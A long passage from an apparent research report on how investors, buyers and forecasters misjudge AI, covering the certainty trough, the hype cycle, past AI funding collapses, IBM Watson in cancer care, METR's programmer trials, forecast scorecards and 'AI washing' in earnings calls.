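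These accounts come from sellers, who have a reason to present themselves as careful scientists surrounded by ignorant investors. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT was released. They cannot show how many investors lack technical knowledge, but they are better evidence of what founders believe investors want. That belief is enough to make a founder claim the label, even if some investors would have preferred a plainer account.

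### Who doubts least

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, argues that the people who report the least doubt about a technology are those who use it or have committed themselves to it without building it. The engineers who build and test a system have doubts because they know how many things can go wrong. People who oppose the system, or back a competing one, also doubt it. MacKenzie therefore calls it an oversimplification to say that the people closest to a technology trust it most and outsiders fear it. The "trough" is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory.

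Brown and Michael applied the idea to xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissue into people. They interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy makers and held focus groups with the public. Scientists close to the work were cautious, as MacKenzie's pattern predicts, but scientists raising money made confident claims. Brown and Michael attribute this to the same person having two roles, and becoming a user of their own research when acting as an entrepreneur. This explanation fits well with the start-up founders who were rigorous at work but used hype in their pitches.

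Disappointment did not affect everyone in the same way. People close to the research had seen xenotransplantation fall short and expected stem cells to do the same, whereas some potential users thought stem cells were different. A hospital director whose last AI purchase failed may similarly believe that the new one has nothing to do with it. (The director may even be right.)

The trough only partly applies to AI buyers. Buyers who are still choosing a product have not yet committed to it, so the theory predicts that their doubt will drop around the time they sign the contract. A satisfied customer whom a vendor offers as a reference has already signed, and is therefore in the trough. That customer may sincerely underestimate the product's faults, even ones a user could see.

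The maker of an AI product is also hard to identify. Many of the founders in the interviews adapted models that large laboratories had built. The engineers at the invoice company may know every weakness of their own software and still trust the underlying model too much, because they are only users of it. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes worse than some users at spotting faults in large climate models, which many teams build together. A clerk who handles credit notes every day may likewise notice errors that the engineers did not think to test for.

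The trough pattern describes how much doubt people express, not how accurate they are. A direct test would be to ask a vendor's engineers, its customers and companies that declined the product how likely the product is to read 90% of invoices a year from now, and then measure the share it reads. If the customers were no more confident than the engineers, the pattern would not apply.

### The hype cycle

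Many investors and managers know these ups and downs through the hype cycle, a chart of expectations over time that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. Gartner divides the cycle into five phases. First, a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking. Expectations then peak while there is still more hype than proof, and fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early users report poor performance and low returns. Users then learn what the technology is good for, and finally it becomes mainstream. In its chart of emerging technologies for 2024, Gartner (2024) placed generative AI past the peak.

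Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle in Gartner's databases and found that the records did not match the model well. The Economist followed technologies from one year's chart to the next, extending earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany. Only about a fifth went through the whole sequence from excitement to disappointment to widespread use. Cloud computing rose without a bust, while carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers boomed, then fell and did not recover. About six in ten of the technologies that reached the disappointment stage did not recover.

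If the fifth of technologies that completed the cycle are the ones that recovered from the trough, then about half of all the technologies fell into it (0.2 ÷ 0.4). When a vendor assures a disappointed customer that a technology is "in the trough" and bound to recover, the chance of recovery is about 40%. The vendor's own product may fail even if the technology recovers.

The estimate is itself uncertain, because Gartner's analysts place technologies on the chart by judgement and some technologies that had not recovered by 2024 may do so later. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), Mullany notes that the first chart, in 1995, showed speech recognition as almost mature, but it took decades longer to get there.

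Brown and Michael identify a deeper problem, that stories of this kind are circular. People infer that a technology is at an early stage because expectations are high, and then explain the high expectations by the early stage. A believer can treat excitement as the peak and disappointment as the trough, so nothing that happens counts against the theory. AI also does not fit a single cycle, since funding and interest fell in the 1970s and again around 1990, in periods known as AI winters, and recovered each time.

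### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists a computer that translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, and the organisers had picked sentences that it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, predicted that computers would translate important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three. American agencies, which wanted to read Soviet science, spent about $20 million on the field over the next decade.

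In 1964 the agencies funding machine translation research asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the results. The Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs. Its members included linguists and computer scientists, some of whom had worked on machine translation. The committee compared the quality, speed and cost of machine and human translation, and found that the government had no shortage of translators. Raw machine output was mostly decipherable but slow to read and sometimes misleading, and correcting it took so much work that using it saved little or no money.

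The committee concluded in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended continued research on computers and language, but American funding for machine translation nearly stopped for more than a decade.

The committee's check was thorough, but it mainly compared machines with professional translators. Scientists at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee kept using unedited output from the Georgetown system for years, and in a later survey of users there and at a European research centre, over 90% called the quality good or acceptable. This approval could be an example of the certainty trough, or a correct judgement by people who only needed to know whether a Russian paper was worth a proper translation.

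Machine translation did work later, using other methods. In 1977, a Canadian system began translating weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences. Free online translators became popular in the 2000s. Their quality rose sharply around 2016, when they switched to neural networks, which learn from large numbers of translated texts.

### The Lighthill report

Researchers in general AI made equally bold promises. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding, and it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid dynamics, for an outsider's view.

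For his 1973 report on AI, Lighthill read the literature and consulted researchers but ran no tests. He praised some work on automating particular tasks and on modelling the brain, but saw little value in building general-purpose robots to link the two. He wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised".

The main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so a program that searches six turns ahead faces about 730 million (30⁶) sequences. Searching eight turns ahead means about 656 billion. A program could therefore solve toy problems by searching through the possibilities and still fail on real ones. Lighthill thought that a program could avoid this only if people gave it detailed knowledge of its subject.

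John McCarthy, another founder of AI, objected that Lighthill had left out the study of intelligence as a subject in its own right. McCarthy and the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie debated Lighthill on the BBC in 1973, but the council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities until a new government programme began in 1983. The people who had built the systems defended them most firmly in public, which does not fit MacKenzie's pattern well. It fits Brown and Michael's version better, because those researchers were also asking for money.

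Simon's chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules which their builders collect by interviewing specialists. The promise was that a firm could copy the knowledge of its scarcest staff. Digital Equipment Corporation successfully used the best-known one, XCON, to check that customers' computer orders included all the right parts, and estimated that the system saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

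Investors funded companies that sold tools for building such systems. They also backed Symbolics and Lisp Machines, two companies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that made computers to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Japan announced a ten-year national project on intelligent computers, and the American and British governments responded with programmes of their own.

No committee examined the expert-systems wave, so customers found out for themselves that the systems were expensive to maintain. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and Digital had to change about half of them every year as its products changed. Buyers could not have seen that cost in a demonstration. The information-systems researcher Grandon Gill later traced nearly 100 early commercial systems and found that by 1992 only about a third were still in active use. Most of the others fell out of use because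 their users had never accepted them, the developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because of technical failure.

The Lisp computers failed for a different reason. They did what their makers said, but by 1987 ordinary workstations ran Lisp about as well for much less money. The manufacturers Lisp Machines and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1987 and 1993, respectively. An investor who had the computers technically tested would have received a good report and still lost the investment.

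At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, researchers on a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" had already warned that inflated expectations could end in a collapse of funding. Buyers did not share the doubts of the people making the technology, as the certainty trough predicts.

Rule-based software survived in tax programs, credit decisions and order checking, mostly under other names. By the 1990s many researchers avoided the term "AI" because it put funders off.

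### IBM Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson beat two champions on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then presented it as a future adviser to cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started a project with IBM and had spent about $62 million on it when it put the work on hold in 2016, with doctors not yet using the system to treat patients.

Auditors from the University of Texas System examined the contracts for the $62 million project. They found that several fees were just below the amount that required the board's approval, and that the system did not work with the hospital's new electronic records. They said they were giving no opinion on whether the technology itself worked.

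IBM sold hospitals in several countries a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which the New York cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering had helped to train. Some buyers compared its advice with their own doctors' decisions. A hospital in India reported 93% agreement on breast cancer, up from 73% before its doctors reconsidered the cases where they and Watson had disagreed. A hospital in South Korea reported about 49% agreement on colon cancer. Agreement with doctors doesn't show whether patients do better, and no trial measured that.

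In 2018 the health news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents about Watson. They described unsafe recommendations and training on invented patients, and quoted a doctor at a Florida hospital telling IBM that the hospital had bought Watson for marketing. Contrary to the certainty trough, the doctors who used Watson noticed its faults quickly, probably because they could compare each recommendation with their own judgement. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business.

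IBM's Watson had trouble with doctors' written notes. In tests at MD Anderson, it identified diagnoses more than 90% of the time but got the timing of treatments right only about 65% of the time. Today's language models read such notes much better, which removes one of the obstacles to software improving cancer treatment as IBM promised.

### Where the sceptics went wrong

In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers in machine translation, argued that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible. He based his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a child who finds a lost toy box. A reader knows that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, so this pen must be a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought a computer would need a universal encyclopedia to work this out, and dismissed that as a fantasy. Current language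 models routinely interpret the sentence correctly because they learned this sort of knowledge from enormous amounts of text.

Lighthill made a similar mistake. He was right that search without knowledge fails on large problems, but he assumed that people would have to put the knowledge in by hand. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, learned the game by playing against itself and beat the strongest conventional program.

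The arguments against machine translation and computer chess were sound about the methods of the day but wrong about the tasks themselves. People could already translate and play chess from the same information, so there was no reason in principle why a machine could not. Nobody can tell from a face whether someone is a criminal, so the failure of machines to do it is much more likely to be permanent. Whether people can do a task is only a rough guide to whether machines will, because machines can sometimes find patterns that people miss, and human ability is not a basis for predicting how long a machine will take to match it.

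Backing a technology decades too early can be as bad for an investor as backing one that never works. Someone who needs a return of 10% a year must get back about 45 times the stake after 40 years (1.1⁴⁰ ≈ 45), and few companies last that long. A public research funder can wait longer, so the near-total withdrawal from machine translation after 1966 was probably a mistake. Buyers have the shortest horizon, so an agency that needed Russian papers in English in 1966 was right to hire translators.

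## Experiments and scored forecasts: how well people judge AI ability

Researchers can measure how often investors and buyers misjudge AI, and by how much, by recording their judgements and later comparing them with outcomes. Such studies have found that people expected too much of AI tools they were using and too little of AI as a field. The famous failures in the history of AI funding cannot show how common or how large these errors are.

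### Guessing the next answer from the last one

A buyer who has watched a product handle a few cases has to guess how it will do on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make that guess. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law to puzzles about footballers who swap positions.

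People usually kept their first estimate when the two questions were chosen at random, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that seemed likely to change minds. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimate. It predicted that they would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A correct answer to an easy question does little to raise people's expectations of an AI model on hard ones, but a wrong answer lowers them. Vendors therefore have good reason to keep even trivial errors out of a demonstration.

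A more capable model can do worse in use if people misjudge what it can do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. Suppose a user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic, and it gets all 100 questions right. The user decides that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model is then the worse choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

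To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's expectations with the answers of eight language models. They scored each case with this formula:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. α is 1 for someone who would use the model whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, and 99 for someone who requires 99%. The researchers then scaled the average to run from 0 to 1.

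GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% threshold, 0.569. At the 99% threshold it had the worst, 0.379, while a small model called Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that reversal is thin. The score at the 99% threshold depends almost entirely on questions that a model gets wrong, and judging by the scores, people gave each of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only a point or two, which could be chance in a sample of 500 question pairs. The beliefs in this part of the study were also predicted by BERT rather than collected directly from people. Because the pairs were random, most of the beliefs were probably people's starting expectations, unchanged by one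 unrelated answer.

All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking is no guide to current products. But newer models still have uneven abilities, which is what misleads people in the calculus example. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, leads in mathematics but not in software engineering. A company that sees its invoice software read a crumpled handwritten bill may still be wrong to use it for credit notes, which look simpler to a person.

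Vafa and colleagues showed people only one AI answer at a time. A buyer can look at fifty, and it's an open question how much better people judge what the AI can do after seeing that many.

### Wanting AI without rating it highly

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI want it more, but not because they overestimate what it can do.

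Researchers first compared 27 countries. Where more people had AI skills and AI jobs, a smaller share of the public agreed with statements such as that AI products make life easier. Differences in income, education and life expectancy accounted for about 40% of the link. Six further studies tested individuals with 17 or 25 questions about AI and then measured their interest in it. In one, 234 American undergraduates rated on a five-point scale how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments. Students who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings about half a point lower on average.

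To find the cause, the researchers studied a sample of 1,006 people representative of the United States. Those who scored lower agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", and this explained part of their greater interest. In another study, of 1,000 people, lower scorers also felt more awe at AI. Yet they rated AI as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or flying a plane, and they were more afraid of its effect on humanity.

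So the study is weak evidence that non-experts overestimate AI. The participants who knew less about AI rated its ability lower. The researchers did not compare either group's opinion with what AI could do, so both could have been too high or too low. The study does suggest that a buyer can want a product without overestimating its accuracy. If so, an honest accuracy figure would do little to reduce their enthusiasm. A supplementary experiment found only suggestive evidence that the link weakened when the researchers encouraged people to base their decisions on capability and efficiency.

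The pattern also depends on the task. It appeared for work that seems to need human qualities, such as humour or emotion. In the last study, it reversed for tasks that both people and machines seem equipped to do, where participants who knew more about AI were keener on it. Interviewing job applicants or comforting patients is closer to the first kind of work, and reading invoices is closer to the second.

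None of the studies changed how much participants knew, so something else associated with low scores, such as carelessness, may explain part of the link. In the student study, 42% of participants failed a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions, and they tended to score lower on the AI test. The result held when the researchers excluded them.

### When backers learn that a project used AI

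People with money at stake can react to AI in the opposite way. On the website Kickstarter, people pay in advance for games, gadgets and films that creators hope to make. Since 29 August 2023, creators have had to state whether and how they used AI in a project. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared 35,832 projects from the year before and the year after the rule took effect. They identified AI projects by keywords and used the rest to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

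After the rule, the money raised by AI projects fell by 39.8% relative to other projects, and the number of backers fell by 23.9%. AI projects went from raising about 25% more than comparable projects to raising about 25% less.

Wang and Liang proposed two mechanisms and tested them in four online experiments, in which participants read real or edited Kickstarter disclosures. The first is doubt about the creator's competence, which grew as AI did more of the work. The second is suspicion of AI washing. Vague or gushing disclosures raised this suspicion, which made the creator seem less competent. Detailed and personal disclosures reduced the suspicion.

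These backers sensibly preferred specific explanations to enthusiasm, but a weak creator can also give a detailed, personal account. The study measured funding rather than the quality of what the backers eventually received, so it does not show whether they avoided bad projects or turned down good ones.

The size of the fall is uncertain as well. About 5,300 projects over the two years matched the keywords, but only about 1,200 declared any use of AI after the rule, so the estimate probably includes many that mentioned AI without declaring it. Attitudes to AI in creative work may also have worsened that year for other reasons. AI projects and other projects followed similar trends before the rule, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't rule out such a change.

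Most of the projects were not AI products, and a backer who dislikes AI-drawn illustrations in a board game is not judging what AI can do. The result mainly shows that the AI label can put off other funders, though the start-up founders in the previous section felt pressed to use it with investors.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

The best evidence of people overrating a tool comes from a trial that measured the tool's effect as well as their opinion of it. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial for METR with 16 experienced programmers and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, in a large software project they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided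 whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. The forecasters knew the study's design and could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer, or $100 in about a third of cases. The table shows what each percentage would mean for a job that takes two hours without AI.

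| | Change in time with AI | A two-hour job takes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The programmers were slower with AI but finished the study believing it had made them faster. Their forecasts for individual jobs matched the actual times fairly well (the correlation was about 0.6), so their mistake was specific to the effect of AI.

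Screen recordings suggest how this happened. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it giving the AI instructions, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for quicker work. Becker and colleagues thought the evidence that AI reduced effort was unclear. If it did, the tool had a benefit that the trial did not count.

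This result matters to buyers because after a pilot many companies just ask the staff whether the tool helped. A company that asked these 16 people would have heard that it saved a fifth of their time. Based on the certainty trough, we would expect users to have too little doubt, but the machine learning experts, who are closer to the makers, were even less accurate.

The trial covered one kind of work. The programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues thought both factors had contributed to the slowdown, and expected that people working on small new projects, or in unfamiliar code, could gain a lot from AI. With only 16 programmers, the range of plausible results was wide, from 2% slower to 39% slower, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the forecasts.

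### Why METR could not repeat the measurement

The tools in that trial are now well out of date. In August 2025 METR began a new trial in which ten of the original programmers and 47 others worked on more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that it could not tell from the data how much AI was helping.

The main problem was that more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some jobs from the study for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

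For example, suppose a programmer has ten jobs. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and one takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, nearly in half. If the programmer keeps the tenth job out of the trial, the measured time savings are zero.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away other programmers. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and could not say how long a job had taken. One participant completed none of the jobs assigned by coin toss to be done without AI.

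In the raw figures, the original programmers saved 18% of their time and the new ones saved 4%. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect, and the first runs from a 38% saving to a 9% loss. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and that the raw figures understate the speedup. The experts' forecast of a 38% or 39% saving, badly wrong for early 2025, may therefore have come true for some programmers a year later.

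The reluctance to work without AI suggests that the tools had become useful, since people were turning down paid work to keep them. But this isn't conclusive, because the programmers in the first trial also liked the tool, and most kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down.

### What workers say AI is worth

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but they depend on the kind of self-assessment that was inaccurate in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers, how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to three versions of a question about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI.

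Gains in speed and value differ partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise not have done. With AI, a researcher can build an interactive chart in one hour instead of three, a threefold gain in speed. If the chart hardly matters to the project and nobody would have spent three hours on it, it adds almost no value. An employer who buys a tool because of a reported threefold speed-up may be paying largely for such low-value work.

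METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of people invited by email responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

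Respondents also estimated in retrospect that their gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times. The first trial was running then, and the other programmers in it were slower with AI but thought they were faster. The two groups did different work, so the estimate and the trial result could both be right, but the trial is a reason to be cautious about the estimate.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Forecasters in METR's trial overestimated an AI tool, but over the following year and a half, forecasters mostly underestimated progress in the field. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions that various groups had made since early 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less,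 and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd estimates that events these leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
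| Length of task that models finish 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

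Todd gives two reasons for having set the forecasts too low. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the old pace and the faster one. Second, Todd underestimated how quickly test scores climb when progress is steady, since going from 10% to 20% is then no bigger a step than going from 2% to 4%.

The record is less damning if other forecasters also misjudged the pace of AI progress. All these forecasts depended on how fast AI would improve, so a single surprise about the pace could have made them all too low. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same people forecasting the same way would have been too high on nearly everything. The scores show that forecasters misjudged this period, but they are much weaker evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate AI in general.

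Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median survey forecasts with scores at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the score was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the score was 72.6%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

Two investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, started one of these records, the annual State of AI Report, which publishes predictions each year and grades them the next. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Publishing the grades is unusually open, and a success rate of about half may be respectable for bold predictions. But the report's authors chose and graded their own predictions, and the totals don't show whether they expected too much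 or too little when they were wrong.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### How to count $100 billion

The revenue figure needs checking because OpenAI and Anthropic count their sales differently. Both sell partly through cloud providers. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that when a customer pays a provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which the news site Semafor put at $20 of the $100. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer.

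In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at $70 billion a year. The real figure was $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. According to Mills, the higher figure came from information OpenAI had given investors, who wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

Todd took the $100 billion figure for July from Epoch AI, which tracks reports of each company's revenue. Epoch annualises revenue by projecting recent sales, such as last month's, over a year. If its total adds up what each company reports, it includes all of Anthropic's sales but only OpenAI's share of its own sales.

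That could change the score. If the July total included the whole $20 billion that disappeared in October, it would have been $80 billion without it. That is below the superforecasters' $90 billion, but July was five months before the date they were forecasting for. By early autumn OpenAI was at $50 billion and Anthropic, by Todd's account, was at about $65 billion. For the two together to fall below $90 billion, OpenAI's method would have to remove more than $25 billion from Anthropic's figure. If cloud providers kept $80 of every $100, as in Semafor's description of OpenAI's sales, about half of Anthropic's sales would have to go through them. The superforecasters' forecast was probably too low, but the evidence for this row is the weakest in the table.

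Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) adds that accounting cannot explain the whole revenue gap between the two companies. A problem like this can mislead investors whether or not they have technical knowledge. Even a correct revenue figure measures what customers pay, which can be a poor guide to whether a product works when its quality stays hidden.

### Overrating the tool and underrating the field

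AI experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI. Machine learning specialists expected it to cut programmers' time by 38%, but it added 19%. AI researchers expected a mathematical breakthrough to come 28 years later than it did.

One explanation is that forecasts about the field and forecasts about a tool measure different things. A forecast about the field usually concerns the best model's score on a clean test with known answers. A forecast about a tool concerns what happens when people with their own habits use it on untidy work, check its output and repair its mistakes. Someone who follows the scores closely can therefore conclude that the tool must save time. The forecasts about the economy fit this explanation, since scores rose far faster than expected while output and employment barely moved. So does Epoch's trial on its own work, in which the models with the best benchmark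 scores fell short of its standard for employees. The share of work tasks done with AI fits less well, because it also grew faster than most people expected. But that figure counts how often people use AI, as the 16 programmers did, and doesn't show whether it saves them time.

Another possibility is that people overrated AI tools in early 2025 and have since stopped. METR's trial tested tools that are now nearly two years old, and its follow-up produced no usable answer. If a sound trial of current tools found larger time savings than experts predicted, the contrast between tool and field would reflect a difference in dates.

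On either explanation, a buyer should be careful about long contracts. A company that signs up for five years because of a good demonstration risks overrating what the product does now and underrating what a rival's will do in two years. An investor can be right about the field's progress and still lose everything on one company, as the backers of Lisp machines did.

### Who took part

Almost none of the people in these studies were professional investors or purchasers. They were paid survey participants, students, members of the public backing games and gadgets, programmers, academics and hobby forecasters. In one small exception, Tully and colleagues asked 36 senior executives of a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose the customers who knew more about AI. The evidence suggests that this was a mistake for products that seem to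 need human qualities. But the question was about customers, so the answers reveal little about how the executives would judge an AI system offered to them.

Professionals could do better than these participants. They can ask for a trial, call other customers and hire an engineer, and many decide in committees that include a sceptic, while a person on Prolific gets a few seconds and one example. But professionals could also do worse, because they hear from vendors who have prepared for the meeting, they worry about missing out, and some need an AI project to announce. The economists and machine learning specialists had expertise and were offered a cash reward, but their forecasts were less accurate than those of the programmers doing the work.

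METR suggests that future surveys should question managers or productivity researchers, who may give more grounded answers than workers. The people surveyed would then be more like those who buy AI products. But managers' answers would be better only if they had measured the work themselves, since a manager who relied on the 16 programmers' estimates would also have reported a 20% saving.

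## Market data: how prices and checks respond to AI claims

Researchers can study professional investors through records of their decisions, without recruiting them for an experiment. They can use share prices to see how the stock market responded to a company's claims about AI, and phone-location data to see how long venture investors spent with a start-up before funding it.

### Talk and walk

In *AI Washing*, Li (2025) studied 721 American listed companies from 2016 to mid-2024. Li excluded information and technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than sell it. Each company had mentioned AI on at least one earnings call, the quarterly event where managers present results to investors. The sample has 20,135 observations, one per company per quarter.

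Li calls a company's public claims "AI talk" and its actual investment "AI walk". Li measured talk from managers' prepared remarks, excluding their answers to questions. For each year, Li picked the 100 terms closest to "AI", using an algorithm that learns which words appear in similar contexts. Li then used ChatGPT to answer questions about the passages containing those terms, such as whether the company was actively investing in AI, and kept only passages about current in-house projects that needed staff with AI skills. The talk score is the number of AI terms in those passages, weighted by how close each term is to "AI" and divided by the length of the remarks.

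Walk is the share of a company's jobs whose descriptions in employees' résumés contain at least one of that year's AI terms. The average is 0.39%.

Companies that talked more about AI also had more AI staff, but mainly because large, well-funded companies do more of both. Li therefore compared each company with itself over time. When a company talked more about AI than usual, its share of AI staff did not rise over the next two years. Before 2019, talk about AI had predicted AI hiring, but the link later faded.

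One objection is that a company describing a current project may already have hired the people for it. On a later conference poster, Li counted talk of future plans instead, and it still did not predict hiring. Li could have missed a weak link, though, because at least three quarters of the observations contain no talk that met the criteria.

Li also checked the measures against patents. Companies that added AI staff later filed more AI patents, and those that started talking more about AI filed slightly fewer.

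### What share prices did

Li next compared talk and walk with abnormal returns, which are a share's returns minus the market's. The table shows the difference in abnormal return, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more talk or walk. The third column is the sum of two of Li's estimates.

| Period | Talk | Talk with no AI staff in the next year | AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
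| Three days around the earnings announcement | +0.25 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| 180 trading days | +0.87 | −0.01 | +5.4 |
| 270 trading days | +1.47 | −0.57 | +24.2 |
| 360 trading days | +1.39 | −1.16 | +25.2 |

The first reaction to talk about AI was positive but tiny. A company worth $1 billion would gain about $2.5 million from an amount of talk that fewer than one in 20 observations reach. Li's table also dates the talk one quarter before the return. If that means the previous call, the gain was not an immediate reaction.

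Li concludes that only companies with AI staff, not those that merely talk about AI, have better returns in the long run. The evidence is weak at 180 days, when talk still went with a small gain and the result for AI staff was only marginally significant. From 270 days, the effect of AI staff is clear, as is the penalty for talk without staff.

The 25-point gain goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff, which few companies made. That increase equals 1.2% of a company's jobs, three times the average share of AI jobs. Differences between companies account for about 93% of the variation in AI staff in Li's regressions, so a typical change within a company is about a quarter of a standard deviation (√0.07 ≈ 0.26), which would go with a gain of about 6 points. The poster, which uses revised measures, gives a gain of 9.3% over 12 months for a full standard deviation, so the estimate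 depends heavily on how Li defines talk and walk. Companies that expect to do well may also hire more AI staff, in which case the hiring did not cause the gains.

According to the poster, AI talk raises the share price by 0.2% over three days, but within a year the gain becomes a loss of 1.9%. The loss is almost ten times the gain, so it can't be only a correction of that gain. Either optimism kept building after the call, or companies that talk a lot about AI tend to have other bad news later. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper that ranks companies by their AI talk and by their actual AI effort, reports a similar pattern, with overvaluation lasting about three quarters.

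The rise and later fall suggest that investors overestimate companies that make empty AI claims, though only a little and for a few months.

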